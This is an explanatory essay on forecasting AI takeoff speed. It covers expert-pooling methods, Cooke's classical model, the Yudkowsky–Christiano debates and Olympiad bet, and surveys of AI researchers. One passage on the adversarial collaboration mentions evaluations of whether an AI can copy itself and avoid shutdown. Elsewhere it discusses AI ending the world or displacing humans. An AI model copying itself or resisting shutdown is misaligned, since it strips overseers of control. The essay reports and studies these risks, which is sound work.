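Forecasts of takeoff speed are often given as lengths of time, and combining them also requires choosing whether to average the probabilities or the durations. Suppose one expert is sure that takeoff will last one year and another is sure that it will last ten. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of each, while averaging their durations gives 5.5 years, a length that both experts rule out.

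The same thing happens when experts give ranges. Let F₁(t) and F₂(t) be the probabilities that the two experts assign to a takeoff of at most t years, and let Q₁(p) and Q₂(p) be their quantiles, the durations they think takeoff has probability p of not exceeding. The two methods are:

Linear pooling: F(t) = ½F₁(t) + ½F₂(t)

Quantile averaging: Q(p) = ½Q₁(p) + ½Q₂(p)

If one expert's 90% range is 6 to 18 months and the other's is 8 to 12 years, quantile averaging produces a range of 4¼ to 6¾ years, which overlaps with neither. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the spread of the result does not depend on how far apart the experts are. Moving the slower expert's range fifty years later would make the averaged range later but no wider. With linear pooling, the variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their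 means, so disagreement adds to the uncertainty. If one expert is certain of one year and the other is certain of ten, the standard deviation is 4.5 years under linear pooling and zero under quantile averaging.

Quantile averaging also depends on the scale used. The average of one year and ten years is 5.5 years, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 3.2 years, and doing the same with speeds (1 and 0.1 takeoffs per year) gives 1.8 years. Linear pooling gives the same two peaks on any scale.

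*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and colleagues, shows that both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution, which can make for a better forecast. Its data were professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth. Economists predicting next year's inflation use similar data and methods, so their disagreements may be mostly noise that averaging removes. Taylor and Meng also point out that averaging probabilities, or linear pooling, tends to increase the spread, which makes the combined forecast worse if the individual forecasts were already wide enough.

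Quantile averaging has a worse record where experts differ more deeply. Cooke checked pooled ranges from 49 expert studies against questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the quantile-averaged ranges as inaccurate in 28 studies, but rejected linear pools with equal weights in only two. Cooke adds that quantile averaging does suit interpolation. For example, if experts have estimated how widely a pollution plume spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres, averaging the quantiles is a sensible way to estimate the spread at 15.

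Even for a single best guess, it is better to pool the experts' whole distributions and take the median than to average their individual medians. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted pool.

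For takeoff, the two-peaked distribution is usually more useful. A government that plans for a takeoff of 5.5 years might start a three-year programme of legislation and think it had time to spare. But the pooled probabilities give a 50% chance that takeoff would be over within the programme's first year.

### Cooke's classical model

Equal weighting gives a reckless expert as much influence as a careful one. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. He called it the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

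The analysts first collect test questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers, but the analysts must know them or be able to find them soon afterwards. The experts then answer both the test questions and the questions of interest by giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity.

The calibration score, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, compares the experts' percentiles with the true answers. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Let pᵢ be these four expected shares, sᵢ the shares that actually occurred, and n the number of questions. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, give the test statistic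 as 2n times the following sum:

s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The score is the probability that a mismatch at least this large would arise by chance if the expert's percentiles were right. With sixteen questions, an expert scores about 0.99 if the four intervals contain 1, 7, 7 and 1 of the true values. The score drops to about 0.001 if each interval contains 4, because half of the true values then fall outside the expert's 90% ranges.

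An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so experts also get an information score. For each question, the analysts choose an interval of length R that contains everyone's answers and the truth, with a margin at both ends. The expert's percentiles divide this interval into four parts with widths w₁ to w₄, and pᵢ is the probability the expert assigns to part i. The information score is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢR/wᵢ) over the four parts, averaged over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval, and it rises as the ranges get narrower.

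Each expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy multiplied by their information, but experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. With this cutoff, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by reporting what they believe. The analysts can set the cutoff at a conventional level or at whatever value gives the pooled forecast the best score. They then take a weighted average of the experts' full distributions, called a linear pool. Accuracy affects the weights much more than information does, because it varies far more between experts.

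### The ice-sheet panel

Sea-level rise resembles takeoff in that the worst outcomes depend on feedback that might run away, computer models give different results, and nobody has observed those outcomes. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, applied Cooke's model to the melting of the Greenland, East Antarctic and West Antarctic ice sheets. In early 2018 they held two-day workshops with 22 glaciologists, 13 in Washington and nine near London. The experts could discuss the questions as a group but answered them privately. On the second day the organisers showed them provisional results and let them revise their answers, but few did.

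The experts considered two scenarios, in which the world warmed to 2 °C or 5 °C above its pre-industrial temperature by 2100 and then stayed at that level. For each, they estimated how much sea level would change by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 because of snowfall, surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea. The organisers specified temperatures rather than emissions so that disagreements about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide would not be mixed with disagreements about ice. A takeoff survey could similarly fix the amount of computing power.

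The experts also estimated how likely the processes are to reach extremes together. For instance, they estimated how likely surface melting is to exceed an expert's 95th percentile if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeds its own 95th percentile. The probability would be 5% if the two were independent, but a very warm Arctic could cause both. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by about 15%.

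At 2 °C of warming, the weighted panel's median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 cm, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 cm. At 5 °C, the median was 51 cm and the range 7 to 178 cm. Adding other sources of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water, brought the 5 °C total to a median of 111 cm and a 95th percentile of 238 cm. By 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres. These ranges were wider than those from a similar panel in 2012 because glaciologists had since learned of new ways ice might collapse but did not yet know how much they mattered. Research on AI takeoff could widen forecasts for the same reason.

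Bamber and colleagues report in their supplement that they excluded two experts who had misunderstood a definition or a baseline, leaving 20. The remaining experts' accuracy scores on sixteen test questions ranged from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001. Only eight passed the cutoff of 0.01, and two of them together received 58% of the weight. A higher cutoff would have given the pooled forecast a slightly better score, but it would have left only those two experts.

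The table compares weighted and equal pools for 2100 at 5 °C. The figures leave out about 8 cm that the published results add for melting at the 2000–2010 rate. The supplement makes the comparison twice, once for the eight experts with links between the processes and once for the full panel without those links, so each weighted pool is comparable only with the equal pool that follows it.

| Pool | Median | 90% range |
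|---|---|---|
| Eight experts above the cutoff, weighted by score | 43 cm | −1 to 170 cm |
| The same eight, weighted equally | 46 cm | −1 to 179 cm |
| Two best-scoring experts, weighted by score, processes independent | 51 cm | 1 to 130 cm |
| All 20 experts, weighted equally, processes independent | 81 cm | 12 to 177 cm |

Weighting the eight selected panellists differently would have barely changed the median, but leaving out most of the panel lowered it by 30 cm. The two best scorers had almost equal weights, so nearly all of that drop came from ignoring the other 18. A coastal planner who distrusts the test questions would therefore end up with a noticeably higher central estimate.

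### Performance weights on new questions

Weights based on test questions will naturally do well on those same questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen asked how well they would do on other questions, and Cooke (2008) agreed that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised. The ideal check would be to compare the pooled forecast with the real outcomes, but people mostly consult experts about things that can't be observed for a long time. Researchers therefore usually compute weights from some of the test questions and check the pooled forecast on the rest.

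Early results were mixed. Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies and then none in 40. Colson and Cooke (2017) argue in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Dropping a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the combined forecast is then tested on that same question. When they computed weights from 80% of the test questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

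Winning here means a higher product of accuracy and information, which the method is designed to maximise. On accuracy alone, the weighted pools were slightly worse on new questions, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but their narrower ranges made up for it. Cooke also invented the method and took part in both analyses. However, the weighted pools also did better on other measures. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight pool's in 74% of predictions on held-out questions.

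How much performance weighting improves a panel's forecast depends mostly on whether the panel includes at least one very good judge. In studies where one expert got all the weight, performance weighting roughly doubled the combined score, and in the others it raised the score by about 40%. Individual experts' weights can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues recomputed the ice-sheet weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them ranged from no weight to all of it. They conclude that such tests support the method in general but can't show that a particular set of weights is right.

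To check whether luck could explain the differences between experts, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, giving each imaginary expert a random mixture of real experts' answers. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy would be expected to exceed 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Skill at setting ranges therefore seems real in most panels, although they estimate that luck could explain the differences in about one panel in five. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in their database gave percentiles that a test at the 5% level would reject, which is reason enough to test experts before trusting their ranges.

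### Experts with rival models

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996), a climate researcher objected to pooling forecasts when experts hold rival models of how the world works. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. If half a panel believes that AI research will speed itself up and half believes that the need for experiments will hold it back, a pooled forecast depends mostly on whom the organisers invited.

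The five forecasts show how strong this effect can be, even when nothing about AI changes. Inviting a sixth person who shares the most sceptical forecast, 1%, would lower the mean from 29% to 25% and the geometric mean of odds from 17% to 11%. Inviting someone who shares the 80% forecast would instead raise them to 38% and 25%. Test questions reduce this problem if they can identify the better judges. Otherwise, they only replace one arbitrary set of weights with another.

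Pooling can also hide the reason for a disagreement. Someone who reads only "29%" does not learn that one forecaster thinks a fast takeoff likely and another nearly impossible, or which experiment might change their minds. Even the researchers who developed pooling methods have disagreed about when and how to apply them to sea-level rise. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal re-analysed the 2012 ice-sheet panel by averaging quantiles, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended their own approach in a reply, *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

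The usual answer to Keith is that a decision requires weighting the forecasts, even if nobody writes the weights down. A minister who cares only about expected cost and pays $1 billion for the precaution described earlier is acting as if the chance of a fast takeoff were above 12.5%, while one who refuses is acting as if it were lower. A minister who declines to pool the experts' forecasts still has to make this judgement, and may end up following the most recent advice.

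This reply is right only about decisions that depend on the probability. If a measure is worth taking under both models, nobody needs to weigh them, and planners have methods for finding such measures. When the choice does depend on the weights, it helps to keep the models separate for as long as possible. Suppose a feedback model gives a 70% chance of a fast takeoff and a bottleneck model gives 3%. With weight w on the feedback model, the pooled probability is 0.03 + 0.67w, or 36.5% if the two have equal weight. If new evidence is three times as likely under the feedback model, w rises from 50% to 75% and the forecast to 53%. Readers can see what the forecast depends on, disagree with w, and update it, which they can't do with an average of people's final answers.

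### Test questions for takeoff

Cooke's model could supply weights for takeoff forecasters, but its conditions are hard to meet. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* observes that experts' judgements are difficult to calibrate against known data when the phenomenon is unprecedented and its causes are poorly understood. This difficulty applies to AI takeoff at least as much as to sea-level rise.

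Finding questions is the easier part. Experts could give ranges for the computing power used in next year's largest training run, the cost of running a model of a given ability, or the time that AI tools save on a set of programming tasks. The analysts would know the answers within about a year, or immediately if they asked about unpublished measurements they already had.

The answers would have to be reasonably independent, because the calibration score treats them as if they were. Answers to questions about AI progress may all move together. Suppose progress in one year is so fast that all sixteen true values land above an expert's 95th percentiles. Under the assumption of independence, a well-calibrated expert would have a 0.05¹⁶ chance of this happening, or about 1 in 6.6 × 10²⁰, so the score would be practically zero. But the chance would actually be 5% if all sixteen answers depended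 on a single underlying trend. The weights would then go to whoever happened to expect fast progress that year. A mix of questions about chips, algorithms, business adoption and the conduct of experiments would be safer than sixteen questions about test results.

The questions would also have to be ones on which the rival models predict different answers. A forecaster who expects feedback to speed up AI research and one who expects bottlenecks to slow it may predict much the same for next year's AI systems and disagree only about what happens once AI does most of the research. They could then get identical scores, and weighting their forecasts by score would not favor either view. It would be better to ask about the bottlenecks directly, such as how much a research team slows down when its computing budget is halved. AI companies could measure this, though they may not want to publish the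 results.

Finally, forecasters who are good at today's questions would also have to be good at predicting AI progress under the different conditions of a takeoff. Cooke's 49 studies show only that experts who set good ranges on some test questions tend to set good ranges on others from the same field and the same elicitation. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting how much AI improves in a year while people run the laboratories, but no better than anyone else at predicting what happens when AI runs them.

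## The debates over takeoff speed and the search for a test

Long before anyone surveyed forecasters about takeoff speed, a few people tried to settle the question by argument. The two best-known debates took place in 2008 and 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects takeoff to be very fast and probably fatal to humanity, took part in both.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "go foom". They debated again in person in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

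Yudkowsky expected a fast, local takeoff, with one AI project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He drew his precedents from the history of life. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to human ones, and humans then transformed the planet in a few thousand. But people still think with the brains they inherited, even as their tools improve, while an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky therefore thought past growth rates were a poor guide to how fast AI would advance.

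Hanson drew his precedents from economic history. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but no single tribe or company kept the gains to itself, because others copied the new methods or traded for them. Hanson also looked for earlier groups that had built tools for building better tools. One example, from posts that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected as a book, is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory worked this way but did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry. Hanson expected an AI project to depend on thousands of ideas from elsewhere and to have rivals close behind it.

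Hanson still expected fast change. He thought the next jump in growth would probably come from emulations, human brains scanned and run as software, and that the economy might then double in weeks or months. That could easily count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. The disagreement was more about whether one project or the whole economy would speed up than about how fast the change would be.

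*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes Hanson's scenario look less likely. But Hanson's doubts about a local takeoff don't depend on emulations, and Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side without relying on them.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* set out his case and proposed the test based on world output. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay objection by objection, and the two then argued in a chat room. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript.

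Christiano's argument starts from competition. Before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one that would already be very valuable. If it makes sense to raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, it probably made sense six months earlier to raise half as much to train one that could transform the world, and to profit from it in the meantime. Christiano expects the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research to build up gradually too. AI might take a year to double the pace of research, then six months to double it again, then three. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than as soon as it was about as fast as they were.

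Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in technology can make an enormous difference in impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery, but far less than 10% of their effect on the world. He also used the example of a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. An engineer who saw only the first reactor's output would have little reason to expect the second's, although the designs might be almost identical.

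Christiano and Yudkowsky explained the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans differently. Christiano argued that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build power stations, so this ability could jump when something else changed slightly. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful, and things that people deliberately optimize tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was dismissing the most relevant case and assuming, without defending it, that progress is smooth by default. He argued that evolution produced humans by adding relatively few genes to an ape, so there must be small design changes that produce very broad abilities, and AI researchers might find one.

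Christiano's explanation is plausible, but it only removes a reason to expect a jump. His evidence against a jump is that most innovations have a modest effect. Rob Bensinger questioned the relevance of this evidence in a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person without vast computing power either exists or doesn't, and he did not see what the usual size of innovations had to do with it. One answer is that the usual size gives forecasters a base rate, and they have nothing else to go on until someone finds the algorithm.

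They also disagreed about recent AI. Yudkowsky thought the Go program AlphaGo showed that a team could break a trend using mostly familiar technology. Christiano attributed the break to a large, well-funded laboratory taking over from the individual programmers who had written the earlier Go programs. He expected no such jump in a field where companies had already invested trillions of dollars. A plot of Go programs' ratings against spending could check his explanation, but Christiano admitted that he did not know the history in much detail, and neither of them produced the graph.

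Their expectations for the last years before takeoff were quite different:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Very likely grows 10% in some year | Stays near its trend until AI ends the world |
| Investment | Trillions of dollars go into AI and the hardware it needs | Money may pour in, but the decisive system may come from a neglected corner |
| AI products | Tools such as coding assistants get steadily better and speed up research a lot | Impressive prototypes appear, but regulation keeps many out of wide use |
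| The decisive system | Earlier systems could do nearly the same things, only more slowly | It crosses a threshold that earlier systems did not |

The first row depends on politics as much as on AI. Yudkowsky argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if regulators take years to approve it. He could therefore expect AI to improve smoothly for a while and still predict a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

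### Why a bet was hard to find

Christiano wanted to bet because he and Yudkowsky could each look back at the same events and feel vindicated. But they expected much the same things in the near future. Yudkowsky summarized his own story as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. In both stories, the sensible way to forecast next year is to extend the current trend.

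In bets about the last few years, Christiano would win if AI made world output grow 10% in a year. Yudkowsky could win only once the world was too close to ending for that to happen, when winning would be of little use to him. In a comment on his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano offered to bet at 25% on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before then unless the world was ending.

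The two also differed in how much they were willing to predict. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano expected its value to rise fairly smoothly and thought Yudkowsky should lose a little credit whenever something boring happened.

Christiano suggested a way to score their predictions. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 20% chance to each of five independent surprises and Christiano gives each 5%. If none of them happens, the evidence favours Christiano by 0.95⁵ / 0.8⁵, or about 2.4 to 1. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. From a few dozen such questions, an observer could have learned a good deal about which of them was better at predicting AI. The two discussed machine translation, romantic chatbots and self-driving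 cars, but never settled on the probabilities.

Yudkowsky instead named events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he thought a $10 trillion model would come only after people had faced the danger from AI.

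### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, in the comments on the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement, about how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest sets six hard problems for the world's best school students and gives gold medals to about 8% of them. Yudkowsky thought that AI could get much better at proving theorems if more people worked on it. Christiano first put the chance of a gold-level AI by the end of 2025 below 4%. He then looked at past contests and found that four correct answers had sometimes been enough for gold, so an AI that could try in several years might get an easy one.

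*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives both men's final estimates of the chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold within its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's was about 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. Other forecasters shared his doubts. Metaculus users gave about 8% to a similar question at the time, and most participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament thought gold by 2025 unlikely.

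In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Olympiad coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model, with former medallists as graders (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). The threshold for gold was 35. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

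An observer can work out how much to update with Bayes' rule. Suppose the observer had given the two men's models equal credence, or odds of 1 to 1:

Odds after the result = odds before × (0.16 / 0.08) = 2 to 1

This gives Yudkowsky's model a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, and the probability would have fallen only to 48%. Christiano's model could lose more probability than Yudkowsky's because Christiano had made the bolder forecast.

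But these models were about mathematics contests, so the result is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano had listed the reasons in advance. He was testing his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and the two men were hopeful about similar methods. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem-proving and it mattered little to the economy, so even a sudden jump would hardly have contradicted his view that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields.

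Suppose the observer thinks there is only a 20% chance that the two forecasts reflect anything about takeoff, and otherwise gives gold a 12% chance whether takeoff is fast or slow. The probability of gold is then 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 12% = 12.8% if takeoff will be fast, and 11.2% if it will be slow. If gold is won, an even prior on a fast takeoff would rise to 53%.

Christiano had expected to update more. He wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might move him from 30% to 50% on a hard (very fast) takeoff, though somewhat less if AI did not solve the hardest problems. The full update requires gold to be 2.3 times as likely if takeoff will be hard as if it will not. He reasoned that a win would suggest progress depends on how much engineering effort people choose to make rather than on gradual scaling. This is a fair point, but 2.3 seems too high given his own reasons for caution.

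The details of the win also fit both views. Google's systems scored 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, which looks like steady improvement that came sooner than Christiano expected. But the 2024 systems were specialized and needed two to three days, while the 2025 model worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions, which someone on Yudkowsky's side could see as a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest was a poor test of new abilities. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI had already solved, and the sixth was far harder than any of those. At least five of the six problems had been that easy in only one other year since 2000.

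### An organized attempt to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, took a more systematic approach to a related question, the risk that AI poses to humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed about that risk worked together to find out why. The same design would suit takeoff speed.

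Eleven of the 22 participants were "concerned", all of them specialists on AI or its risks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or others in the effective altruism movement had suggested them. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The organizers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups does not show how much experts disagree in general. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31, reading, writing forecasts and talking online and on video calls.

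At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover. The median skeptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

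The main task was to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before they worried more, while the concerned group would worry less if years passed without them. Yet the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

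A large expected narrowing would have been surprising, because a person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by probability. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might see a 20% chance of good news that would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and otherwise expect to rise to 29.7%, which still averages 25%. The same holds for a skeptic, with different numbers, and the skeptic may think the news that would bring the two forecasts together is unlikely.

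Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- **Too little effort or understanding.** This explains little, since the participants worked for weeks and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.
- **Different expectations for the next few years.** These explain little of the gap, at least on the questions they examined. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.
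- **Different long-term expectations.** There was good evidence for this. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40% to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, but the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100.
- **Different worldviews.** The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fate of animals that had met a more intelligent species.

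The third explanation is the most closely related to takeoff speed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics apparently expect humans to remain in charge for centuries after AI can outperform them at most cognitive work. Takeoff could still be fast in that case, because people might build superintelligence quickly and keep control of it. Rosenberg and colleagues list the long gap in the skeptics' forecasts as a question for further research.

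The discussion achieved little, and that result does carry over. If takeoff forecasters also differ in how far they trust theory and how slowly they expect the world to change, bringing them together will not produce agreement, and neither will the answers to most short-term questions. A question would have to be about the feedback loop itself, as in METR's later pilot study of a threefold acceleration in AI progress.

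### When an equally informed person disagrees

Philosophers call someone with the same evidence and equally good judgement an epistemic peer. They disagree about what to do when a peer reaches a different conclusion.

Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the equal-weight view, on which a peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as one's own. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 a person while the other gets $45. The first friend should not stay confident in $43 just because it is her own answer. Elga adds that if she favoured her own answer in a hundred such disagreements, she would have to conclude that she was the better judge, even though she had never checked which answers were right.

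Thomas Kelly replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence as well as on what others believe. Suppose the evidence for some event supports a probability of 5%, but two careless people say 40% and 60%. On the equal-weight view both should move to 50%, but learning of each other's estimates does not seem to make 50% reasonable. If one of them had instead read the evidence correctly and said 5%, moving towards the other's estimate would make that person's forecast worse. Kelly therefore thinks that a person who has reasoned well may sometimes stand firm. The difficulty is that people who have reasoned badly usually feel equally entitled to stand firm.

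Giving both forecasts equal weight would have required each group in the adversarial collaboration to change its forecast a lot. They would also have had to agree on how to average the forecasts, since the mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The groups had studied much the same material, so neither could easily claim that the other had missed something. But either side could still deny that the other was a peer. A concerned participant could think that superforecasters judge unprecedented events badly, and a superforecaster could think that specialists trust long theoretical arguments too much.

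Elga accepts that this can happen. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about AlphaGo, chimpanzees, regulation and the speed of ordinary innovation, as well as about takeoff. If either sets all of these aside, he has little left by which to judge the other's reliability, so he may have no neutral reason to treat him as a peer. This makes it easier to stand firm on takeoff than on a restaurant bill, but anyone could use the same excuse against any opponent. Scored forecasts help by giving each side some evidence about the other from outside the dispute, though one Olympiad provides only a little.

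Kelly's argument applies only to people who have assessed the evidence well, so it does not cover a minister who has merely read two summaries. Unless one side has a better record or the other has made a clear mistake, the minister has little reason to favour either and should give them roughly equal weight. The minister should not weight the sides by their number of supporters, because many people on one side may have been convinced by the same few essays.

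## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Only a few people took part in those debates, but thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys on similar questions. These surveys can show how common each view is among the people who build AI, though not which view is right.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than thirty years.

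### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace led larger surveys for AI Impacts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2022, and most were kept in 2023. The first two surveys went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the third added four more conferences and journals. The 2022 survey had 738 participants (17% of those contacted), and the October 2023 survey had 2,778 (15%).

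AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. Its October 2025 *FAQ* described the results as coming soon, but they do not seem to have been published. The latest published answers are therefore three years old and predate reasoning models. The 2023 respondents thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it solved one in 2026.

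The organisers tried to get a representative sample. In 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 authors individually, offered each $50, and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to take part. They also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, which matters because researchers at AI companies may think about takeoff differently from academics.

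The survey took about 16 minutes, and few respondents were specialists in forecasting AI. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

### What they said about takeoff

The takeoff questions start from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

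One question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion and asked respondents to choose one of five probability bands for how likely it was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. A second question asked for the chance of a dramatic increase in the rate of global technological progress within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. A third asked for the chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within the same two periods.

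*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the median answers:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
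| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Number of people answering each question | 213–232 | 339–386 | 281–299 |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The organisers gave most questions to a random part of the sample to keep the survey short. In 2023, only about one in nine of the 2,778 respondents answered each takeoff question, which is still enough to estimate a median.

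The survey had no question about how long takeoff would last, but the answers allow a rough estimate. A smooth curve through 20% at two years and 80% at thirty reaches 50% after eight or nine years, depending on the type of curve. For AI vastly better than humans, the midpoint is about twenty years. These curves pass through group medians, so they may not describe any individual's view. Still, twenty years is far longer than Metaculus users' estimate of 7 to 13 months from AGI to superintelligence. HLMI is also a higher bar than AGI, which makes the gap more striking.

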